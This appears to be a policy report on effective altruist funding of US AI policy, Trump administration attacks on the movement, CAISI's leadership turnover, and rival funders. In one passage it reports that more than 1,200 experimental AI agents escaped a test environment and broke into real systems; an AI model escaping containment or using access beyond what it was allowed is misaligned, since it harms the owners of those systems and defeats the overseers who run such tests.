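| A group with few Republican contacts has no tie to effective altruism | It struggles for access | It gets access more easily |
| A group known for its effective altruist money hires well-connected Republicans | Its access improves | Little changes |

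CSET, whose staff includes veterans of intelligence and defence, comes closest to the third case. Republican-led committees have continued to invite it, which supports the explanation based on contacts, although its focus on China also helped.

Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, is evidence to the contrary. It recruited Joe Allen, an associate of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, as a co-founder. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, treated the recruitment as proof of a sophisticated effort by effective altruists to infiltrate the right. Readers persuaded by the article would find the group more suspect for recruiting a conservative. But the article is one hostile writer's argument, and staff in a Republican office might have read it and still taken Allen's call.

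The best evidence would be dated records of an office's meetings with a group before and after the office learned who funded the group, along with interviews in which Republican staff explained whom they had stopped meeting and why. FAI would be a good subject because its conservative credentials do not depend on any one donor. But Good Ventures' limits have made such a study harder by leaving few conservative AI policy grantees to observe when Republicans took power.

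## Attacks on effective altruism by Trump administration officials

Before the autumn of 2025, most critics of effective altruist money in AI policy were journalists, watchdogs and members of Congress. Then David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the complaint inside the White House. He wanted as little regulation of AI as possible, and he had a say in the administration's policy, so he could do more than embarrass a grantee.

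### Two accusations from David Sacks

Sacks first attacked Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic played up the dangers of AI to get rules that favored it over its rivals. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After many years of judging companies' claims, he thought that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincerely concerned about those dangers.

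A month later, Sacks alleged a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to turn the public against AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). "Doomer" is a hostile term for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. He said the plotters were rich effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

The accusation that an AI company exaggerates danger for profit needs different evidence from the accusation that a philanthropist pays for warnings, because either could be true without the other. Critics can connect the two through Anthropic, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among its early investors, but investments in Anthropic did not pay for policy staff in Washington.

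Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donors had changed public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the gap can't show what the donors' money did. A better test would be whether Americans who had heard more from the groups in question were more worried about AI than similar Americans who had heard less.

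Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the AI risks most people feared were cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he was right, the alleged propaganda about extinction had not been very effective by late 2025. He added that a risk does not become less serious because wealthy people believe in it. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy defended its purpose as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

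### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks took his evidence on funding from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She published an early estimate of that funding in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's arguments over AI. Using donors' websites and public databases, she estimated that effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars since 2014 for work on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker.

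She reached $1 billion by adding $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety group behind the New Orleans meeting. In a post reproduced in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she noted that her data had left this money out.

| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, first summary | $500 million | Grants to reduce existential risk from AI |
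| Weiss-Blatt, larger summary | $883 million | Public funding data, without the Future of Life Institute |
| Weiss-Blatt, both summaries with the institute added | About $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | The totals above plus $665 million |
| Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion | Spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving |

The institute's money therefore makes up more than half of the lower total that exceeds $1 billion. It also differs from Weiss-Blatt's first count, which covers grants that donors had made, because an institute can hold its own money for years before spending any.

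She counted money for work on the danger of advanced AI, whether or not it was policy work, so none of her totals measures policy work in Washington. She left out work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. Her map of the field includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She counted a grant to a mathematician who studies how to control future systems the same way as a grant to a think tank near Congress.

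The grants to the best-known Washington recipients give some idea of the difference. Donors tied to effective altruism gave CSET about $105 million, RAND up to $46 million, the Horizon Institute at least $12 million and the Foundation for American Innovation about $1 million:

105 + 46 + 12 + 1 = $164 million.

That is about 16 per cent of the billion Sacks cited. The true amount for Washington is higher, because the sum leaves out smaller grantees and whatever reached Horizon through donor-advised funds. But the sum also includes biosecurity grants and funding for all of CSET's work on China and chips, neither of which really fits Sacks's description of propaganda about doom.

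The estimate from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, is harder to accept. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's summary, which puts the donors' spending at $5.9 billion and their public pledges at another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's total of about $7 billion covers all its causes, so the Bull Moose figure probably includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI. The Bull Moose Project also counted more than $611 million in political donations and found that 99.8 per cent of the candidates who received money were Democrats. Those donations help explain why a Republican official would distrust the donors, but they don't count as spending on AI policy.

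Weiss-Blatt was right that a few donors paid for much of the field, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. She concluded that the field was "a top down" movement with no grassroots. Adelstein thought it was more fragmented, and Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of separate groups fits his description as well as hers. Sharing a donor makes it easier for groups to coordinate, but it isn't evidence that they did.

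### The Pentagon and the movement's name

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, used the movement's name as an insult in a contract dispute. In a post on 27 February 2026, he accused Anthropic of using "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission (Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). Forlini quoted these words in September alongside newer attacks, which can make them look more recent than they are.

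The dispute was about two limits in Anthropic's contract. The company did not want the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Hegseth demanded access to the models for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, he called its terms of service "defective altruism" and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. His order barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Common Dreams. A federal judge later concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

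Most of this would probably have happened to any supplier that refused the same demand. Relations had been poor since 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump's allies in the technology industry, including Elon Musk, used the conflict to present their own companies as loyal. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also long-standing concerns of civil liberties and arms control groups and have no special connection to effective altruism. Hegseth used the label to describe a disagreement over contract terms as an ideological attack. No Washington grantee is publicly known to have lost anything because of the label.

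Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released it to only about 40 organisations. Platformer described officials trying to help agencies get around a legal obstacle that the administration had created. The administration would have had less reason to make that effort if it cared mainly about the company's philosophy.

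The attacks of September 2026 went beyond the earlier argument over a contract. In the middle of the month, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just issued loud warnings about AI, and Trump had quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

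Forlini interprets the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt by officials to discredit a wider public fear before it produced laws. The movement is a convenient target for a Republican administration. In a 2024 survey on the movement's forum, 70 per cent of members leaned left, about the same share were men, and the average age was 32. But Altman also gave such warnings, and he is an unlikely spokesman for the movement, since a board with links to it briefly removed him in 2023.

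Wang (2026) later tried to show that effective altruists had organised the campaign for a slowdown. His article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, was titled *INVESTIGATION* and began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

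Wang traced both nonprofits to the movement. One of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had worked for a grantmaker that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Encode's supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These links are good evidence that people with ties to the movement were ready to act when a crisis came, which is what Muehlhauser had hoped early funding would achieve, but they are poor evidence that those people created the crisis. On 23 July, five days before the letter, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring a means of shutting down AI systems and cited the escape as his reason.

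### Two directors in three months

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, is where a hostile administration could do the most damage to government expertise. The Trump administration had already changed CAISI's purpose once. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", but he kept the agency and told it to evaluate commercial AI systems.

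In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director. Burns had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he knew how companies build and test frontier models. He started on Monday 20 April and had lost the job by Thursday.

The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), attributed the decision to the White House. Its anonymous sources said that officials were worried about Burns's past work at Anthropic and that some senior figures had not known of his selection in advance. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still joining. The department named Chris Fall in his place.

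The Post's version is more convincing, because a department has little reason to replace a new recruit in his first week unless somebody more senior objects. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". He too attributed it to Burns's association with Anthropic, and wrote that Burns had given up valuable stock in the company and moved across the country.

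The reported objection was to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a security risk less than two months earlier, so this case does not clearly show that the effective altruism label did harm. An Anthropic researcher with no ties to effective altruism would probably have met the same objection. Nobody in the published accounts cites Burns's philosophy, or any grant, as a reason.

The label could still have contributed indirectly to Burns's removal. Hegseth had publicly attributed Anthropic's behaviour to effective altruism, and an official who believed him might have assumed that any former employee shared those ideas. Separating the label's influence from that of the Anthropic connection would require a candidate with ties to the movement but none to Anthropic, or internal messages about Burns, and neither has become public. Burns's removal is therefore a loss of capacity in which the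 label may have played a small part.

Burns's replacement, Fall, was qualified, which also limited the loss. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had a long career in government and universities. He was less of a specialist in frontier AI than Burns, but he knew how to run a federal science body. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the departure abrupt, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. Nothing in Fall's career suggests a tie to effective altruism or Anthropic, so there are no grounds for blaming either one for his resignation.

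Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became CAISI's acting director. He already ran its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The vacancy came while the administration was reconsidering how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

### The agency in November

By November the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a very small organisation that had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

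The government's main unit for testing frontier AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Open Philanthropy's founding grant gave one think tank, CSET, slightly more than $10 million a year. The recent attacks on effective altruism can't have caused the unit's low budget, because members of Congress were already asking for more money for it in early 2024, under Biden.

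After Trump's security order of 2 June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI, the federal AI-testing unit, to stop publishing model evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). They planned to move model evaluation into a classified process under the national security agencies. By then CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, which gave companies and researchers a shared set of results.

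Companies can still submit models, so the government has kept at least some of its ability to test them. Congressional staff, universities and the think tanks that effective altruist money helped to build lost the most, because they can no longer check their own work against the agency's results. Secrecy may make sense for a test that shows how to attack a bank, but it makes less sense for every finding about a model's safety.

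Some Republicans wanted CAISI to do more. In June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina (Budd, 2026, in *CAISI Letter*) wrote that more research by the agency's "informed experts" would make America's AI industry more competitive. He sent copies to the treasury and commerce secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency. In August members of Congress asked why the agency's reports had stopped, and OpenAI, which has a stake in how the government tests its products, urged policymakers to give the agency more money.

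Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the agency's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the agency to gain attention and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Either could happen regardless of what anyone thinks of effective altruism.

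### Public opinion, the accord and the elections

The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that opposition to AI appears to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Adelstein's point about what ordinary people fear was therefore weaker by September 2026 than when he made it. The escape of OpenAI's agents and the warnings from AI companies' own chief executives, neither of which depended on grants, explain the poll more simply than propaganda does, though Sacks could take it as proof that the propaganda had worked.

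Officials may also have made the idea of extinction better known by attacking it. Settling that would take a series of polls with the same question and some measure of who had heard the attacks.

Policy had begun to move before September. In Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Ball describes the June order on the voluntary sharing of new models as "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration and a significant loss for Sacks's side. Ball opposed the order, so he had no motive to flatter its supporters.

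Sacks had already left his White House post for the president's council of science advisers, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive. Mythos's hacking ability and Bessent's concerns had apparently done more to change policy than years of think tank reports.

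On 29 September, about two weeks after the Pentagon's slogan, Trump and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary safety accord. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor them. In December it set some deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

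The accord is much weaker than what Alstott proposed in 2023. Still, an administration that mocked "doomers" was asking companies to let outsiders inspect their precautions. It also treated Anthropic as a partner in the accord, seven months after Hegseth accused the company of betrayal.

In the November midterm elections, voters could punish candidates whose supporters had ties to the movement. Anthropic had helped fund the bipartisan Public First network, and Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Amodei personally gave the network's super PAC another $1 million. Sacks had launched his own AI super PAC. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that pro-safety groups did well while industry groups did poorly.

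The same analysis found that AI decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. The victories of Public First's Democrats suggest that a Democrat could win despite a connection to Anthropic or effective altruism. A fair test for Republicans would be whether those Public First backed lost by more than others in similar districts.

### Policy, personnel or neither

The case that the attacks changed policy is weak. Officials wanted less talk of catastrophe and fewer rules, but the attacks were followed by a more worried public, a federal process for reviewing new models before release, a safety accord and a Congress more likely to pass AI laws, though Trump can still veto them.

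The attacks might have helped keep the June order and the September accord voluntary, but the administration had other reasons to prefer voluntary measures. It had revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, before Sacks spoke of a doomer complex, and it feared losing ground to China. There is no sign that the movement's name turned any official against binding rules.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic had clearer consequences, including the supply chain designation and, according to the Post, Burns's removal. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on new Anthropic models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributes the controls to concern that the models could carry out cyberattacks. The Brennan Center notes suspicions that the quarrel played a part, but the administration's allies deny this.

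Burns's case could also discourage other people from applying. A researcher who leaves an AI company for the government may have to sell stock, accept a lower salary and move to Washington, and now has reason to fear being dismissed within a week because of a former employer. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked at Anthropic. If the government won't hire them, its testing agency will lack much of the expertise it needs, whether or not those people have any connection to effective altruism.

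## Other sources of AI policy money and expertise

Effective altruist money may have added less to Washington's expertise on frontier AI than its admirers and critics think. Both groups tend to agree that it paid for most of that expertise, but other donors may have paid for more than either group has noticed, or may have been ready to pay if Open Philanthropy had not funded it first.

### Whether "most" is right

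Nobody has published a full list of the organisations that work on AI policy in Washington. Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* describes an unfinished attempt, begun because no public resource showed where companies, officials, researchers and donors stood. Any count therefore over-represents groups whose funding journalists have investigated, and journalists have taken a particular interest in effective altruist money. The twelve organisations below all do research, testing or advocacy on AI policy, and some information about each one's funding is public.

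| Organisation | Largest known source of money | Effective altruist money | Mainly about frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Open Philanthropy, through Rethink Priorities | Largest source | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy at first | Largest source | Yes |
| RAND's AI centre | Open Philanthropy | Largest source | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its founder at first | Some | Yes |
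| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Anonymous donors at first | Some | Yes |
| CAISI | Government | None | Yes |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy until 2025 | Largest source | No |
| Center for a New American Security | Many donors | Some | No |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | Many donors | Some | No |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Several foundations | Some | No |
| America First Policy Institute | Conservative donors | None known | No |
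| Special Competitive Studies Project | Eric Schmidt | None known | No |

Three of the groups were new in 2023. Matsakis reported that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy relied on money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with anonymous gifts from people in technology and finance, plus Tallinn's $189,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation began with Gastfriend's own money, but Open Philanthropy has since given its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, $3 million over two years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to work on technological competition with China.

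The answer changes with the definition of the field and with what counts as paying for an organisation.

| | Mainly frontier AI (6 organisations) | All AI policy (12 organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist money is the largest known source | 3 (50 per cent) | 4 (33 per cent) |
| Effective altruist money is the largest source or a smaller part | 5 (83 per cent) | 9 (75 per cent) |

Most of these organisations have taken some effective altruist money, but fewer than half depend on it. There are so few of them that a single decision about which to count can change the result. Leaving out CAISI because it is a government body raises the share of frontier AI groups that depend on the money to three in five. Widening the field to AI's effects on jobs and the economy would add the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation, which all won grants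 from OpenAI in August 2026 (Chalfant 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Effective altruist money would then be the largest source for only four of the fifteen organisations.

The count also gives a group with five staff the same weight as CSET. Measured in dollars, the field looks much more concentrated. The November update of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and about $157 million from all the other funders in its main table. Coefficient's share was therefore

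409 ÷ (409 + 157) ≈ 72 per cent.

For 2026, Coefficient is expected to provide $1 billion and other funders about $850 million, which would reduce Coefficient's share to 54 per cent. These sums include technical research worldwide as well as policy work, they count some money twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the funder and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of philanthropy for AI safety, and the figures still support that description.

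Effective altruism money is probably not the largest source of technical specialists in Congress, since TechCongress placed as many people there in 2026 alone as the Washington Examiner counted for Horizon over its whole history.

### Who else was paying before ChatGPT

Several donors gave more to AI than Open Philanthropy gave to AI policy work in Washington. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* lists a $350 million gift to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone. The gift was more than six times CSET's founding grant. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, endowed his own AI research institute with $125 million. Both gifts funded computer science, and neither provided experts for congressional offices to consult.

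| Source | Date and amount | Subject | Could it have replaced effective altruist money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Association for the Advancement of Science | Fellows in government since 1973 | All the sciences | Some Horizon fellowships |
| Hewlett Foundation | $45 million in 2014 | Cybersecurity policy | No, different work |
| Elon Musk | $10 million in 2015 | Research on AI risk | Some research, but little in Washington |
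| Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others | $27 million in 2017 | Ethics and governance of AI | Mostly different work |
| TechCongress | Fellows in Congress by 2017 | Technology in general | Some Horizon fellowships |
| Stephen Schwarzman | $350 million in 2018 | Computing at MIT | No, different work |
| National Security Commission on AI | Public money, 2018 to 2021 | AI and national security | Some of CSET's work |
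| Eric Schmidt | Special Competitive Studies Project, from 2021 | Competition with China | Some of CSET's work, later |

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation gave MIT, Stanford and Berkeley $15 million each to build cybersecurity policy programmes, so it had the money and experience to fund an AI policy centre, as Open Philanthropy did with CSET in 2019. When CSET opened, Hewlett contributed only small sums. It might have given more if Open Philanthropy had not already covered the budget, but there is no public sign that it was planning an AI centre of its own.

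The 2017 fund was the closest thing to a rival programme on AI policy. It started two years before CSET, with about half as much money, and supported work at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab on questions such as fairness in automated decisions. Government needed this expertise, but the work would not have produced a map of the chip supply chain or a translation service for Chinese military documents. Open Philanthropy noted in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI.

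Schmidt is a more plausible substitute. He chaired the national commission on AI, of which Matheny was a member. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and Schmidt founded his project later that year to continue the commission's work. Without CSET, the project might have done some of the same research on chips, two or three years later. The commission also shows that Congress can pay for expert advice itself. But CSET had published on AI chips in 2020, before the commission reported, and Matheny belonged to both, so the commission's conclusions are not good evidence of what policymakers in Washington would have concluded without him.

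Money alone would not have been enough at this stage. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when he first helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants in 2021. Somebody had to recruit a founder and build an institution, which Open Philanthropy had begun doing two years earlier. A donor who became interested in frontier AI in 2021 could not simply have taken over the funding of an existing field.

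Open Philanthropy had much less to invent when it started its fellowship, because TechCongress already had fellows working in Congress. One of the TechCongress alumni who spoke to the 2026 fellows had worked for Senate Republicans on the homeland security committee in 2017, four years before Open Philanthropy advertised its pilot. In 2020 TechCongress also placed a group of fellows to help Congress move its work online. The House then created and funded a permanent digital service, which TechCongress calls the first in any American legislature. That is a better result than Horizon can yet show, because the expertise no longer depends on a donor.

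At least one of Open Philanthropy's first fellows already had a Washington career. According to Open Philanthropy, Joseph Keller, whom it placed at the Brookings Institution, had been a science fellow at the National Science Foundation and then a senior lobbyist for the American Psychological Association, where he worked on AI among other subjects. The fellowship probably gave him more time to specialise in AI, but it did not bring him into policy.

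Existing fellowships would not have taken everyone, however. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had fewer fellows than offices that wanted one, so an extra programme probably added to the total and took few places from other fellows. TechCongress and the association also recruited for science and technology in general, while Horizon looked for people interested in AI and biotechnology. Without Horizon, Congress would probably have had fewer technical fellows, and fewer of those would have worked on AI.

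### Who started paying after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI policy attractive to much larger foundations. In November 2023 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar led another group of ten in a five-year, $500 million programme called Humanity AI. That is $100 million a year, about nine times the annual value of CSET's founding grant.

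The timing fits the idea that other donors would have arrived a few years later anyway, but the subjects fit it less well. The foundations' priorities were democracy, workers' rights, education, culture and corporate accountability, with security as one concern among several. This money would have helped a Senate office a lot if it wanted to know whether AI could make hiring less fair, but much less if it wanted to know how to test a model for its ability to design a virus. Whether the first kind of help can replace the second depends partly on values, because people who think Washington worried too much about extinction would consider the exchange an improvement.

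A closer match for the Horizon fellowship came from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which created a "rapid response" group of AI fellows for Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. These fellows did much the same job as Horizon's and arrived within about two years of Open Philanthropy's first fellows. Without Horizon, then, a senator's office would sometimes have had a fellow whose programme Microsoft helped pay for. That weakens the case that effective altruist money supplied something unique. It also weakens Stretton's complaint about donors with policy interests, because the replacement donors sold the products that Congress was thinking of regulating.

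TechCongress added the *AI Security Fellowship*, formerly called the AI Safety Fellowship, for AI specialists with at least seven years of work or postgraduate study. It pays a stipend of $190,000 a year, and its fellows advise agency leaders and help write technical guidelines on AI safety. The fellowship resembles Horizon's senior level, so the two probably compete for some of the same people.

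Companies also teach congressional staff more directly. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at industry expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other firms. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides worked for members with leading roles on AI legislation. Staff can learn useful things on such a trip, but they are unlikely to hear the best arguments for a rule that their hosts oppose.

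Companies have given only small sums for outside research. OpenAI's August grants went to 14 projects on AI's economic and social effects, which shared $1 million and up to $1 million in credits, according to Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026). That averages about $71,000 in cash per project. The leading AI developers announced a joint safety fund with more than $10 million in October 2023, but it is winding down. Elections have received far more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That exceeds the $164 million in identifiable effective altruist money given to the four best-known Washington grantees.

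### Donors with the same worries

The donors most likely to have paid for the same work were other people who feared catastrophe from AI. Jaan Tallinn has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and the fund's total was $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former investment manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, has made more than 150 grants. It sometimes acted before Coefficient Giving, which admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research and was glad that Zhang's fund was already paying for some.

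These donors could not easily have covered Open Philanthropy's budget as well as their own. In 2025 they and the other funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave $157 million, and they would have had to give about 3.6 times as much to replace Open Philanthropy. By then they had no trouble spending what they had. Zvi found plenty of good applicants in 2024, and in 2025 he found more than the fund could support as those applicants grew. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the bulletin reports that the money seems never to have materialised.

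The Center for AI Safety is close to a natural experiment in losing Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy was funding it in 2023, when it registered its first federal lobbyist, but had stopped by late 2024. Tallinn's fund gave the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one donor's review of the field, classed the centre as good but not short of money. A prominent group could therefore keep going after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. The same review put the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, among its top five candidates for a gift, so smaller groups may have had more trouble finding other donors. The Center for AI Safety had also had time to become well known before it needed other funding, and a group that never received a first grant would not have had that time.

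Swapping donors in this way would have done little to avoid the label. Weiss-Blatt already counted Tallinn's fund as effective altruist money, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. The channels also overlap, since Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million (46 per cent) in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. If effective altruist money means the whole movement's money, most of these other sources count with Open Philanthropy, and the share of policy capacity attributable to effective altruist money rises.

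Grantmakers are confident that they made a difference. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) claims a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed, and estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. Berger told Smith much the same about Redwood, and added that government safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He expected regulators to later hire people who had trained in philanthropic groups.

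CAISI's small budget and the departure of two directors support Berger's point about government. But his claim that Redwood needed philanthropy excludes only government and the market as funders, and doesn't settle whether Tallinn, Schmidt or MacArthur could have paid. The claim was also about technical safety work, which had fewer rival donors than research on China or jobs.

### How the attributable share changes with delay

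An invented example shows how much the answer depends on when another donor would have arrived. Suppose that effective altruist money employs 50 policy staff for six years:

50 × 6 = 300 staff-years.

Without that money, a rival funder would have started two years later and hired half as many people:

25 × 4 = 100 staff-years.

The money therefore added 200 staff-years, and the attributable share is 200 ÷ 300, or two thirds. More generally, if the rival starts *d* years late, it provides 25 × (6 − *d*) staff-years, and the attributable share is

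(6 + *d*) ÷ 12.

| Rival's delay | Rival's staff-years | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 per cent |
| 1 year | 125 | 58 per cent |
| 2 years | 100 | 67 per cent |
| 4 years | 50 | 83 per cent |
| 6 years or more | 0 | 100 per cent |

Each year of delay adds about eight percentage points to the share. The rival's size matters more. If it hired 50 people instead of 25 after two years, it would provide 200 staff-years, and the share would fall from two thirds to one third. If the smaller rival spent only 40 per cent of its time on the same questions, it would replace 40 staff-years, and the share would rise to 260 ÷ 300, or 87 per cent.

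The example unrealistically treats every staff-year as equally useful. An analyst who understood chip supply chains in 2020 was more useful to the officials who wrote the October 2022 controls than one who learned about them in 2023. The example also leaves out what the 50 people would have done otherwise. Some would have worked on AI policy anyway, as Keller might have, so counting their full salaries as new capacity would exaggerate the gain.

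CSET probably belongs towards the bottom of the table, because the best candidate for a rival, Schmidt's project, started at least two years later and covered only part of CSET's work. Horizon's congressional fellowships belong nearer the top, because two other programmes were already running. For groups that concentrate on catastrophic risk, the placement depends on whether Tallinn's money counts as rival funding or as effective altruism funding.

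### The money expected from AI companies

A much larger set of donors is about to appear. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that by 19 November the company and its employees had committed shares to charity that were worth about $144 billion at the price four days later. About $74 billion of that is in a fund that Anthropic owns, and the rest is employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

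Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent a tenth of it annually, as an estimate explained by TNW assumes, they would give $37 billion a year. Most of this will probably go to causes such as global health, animal welfare and medical research. But if 1 per cent went to AI policy, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than twice what the four best-known Washington grantees received in total.

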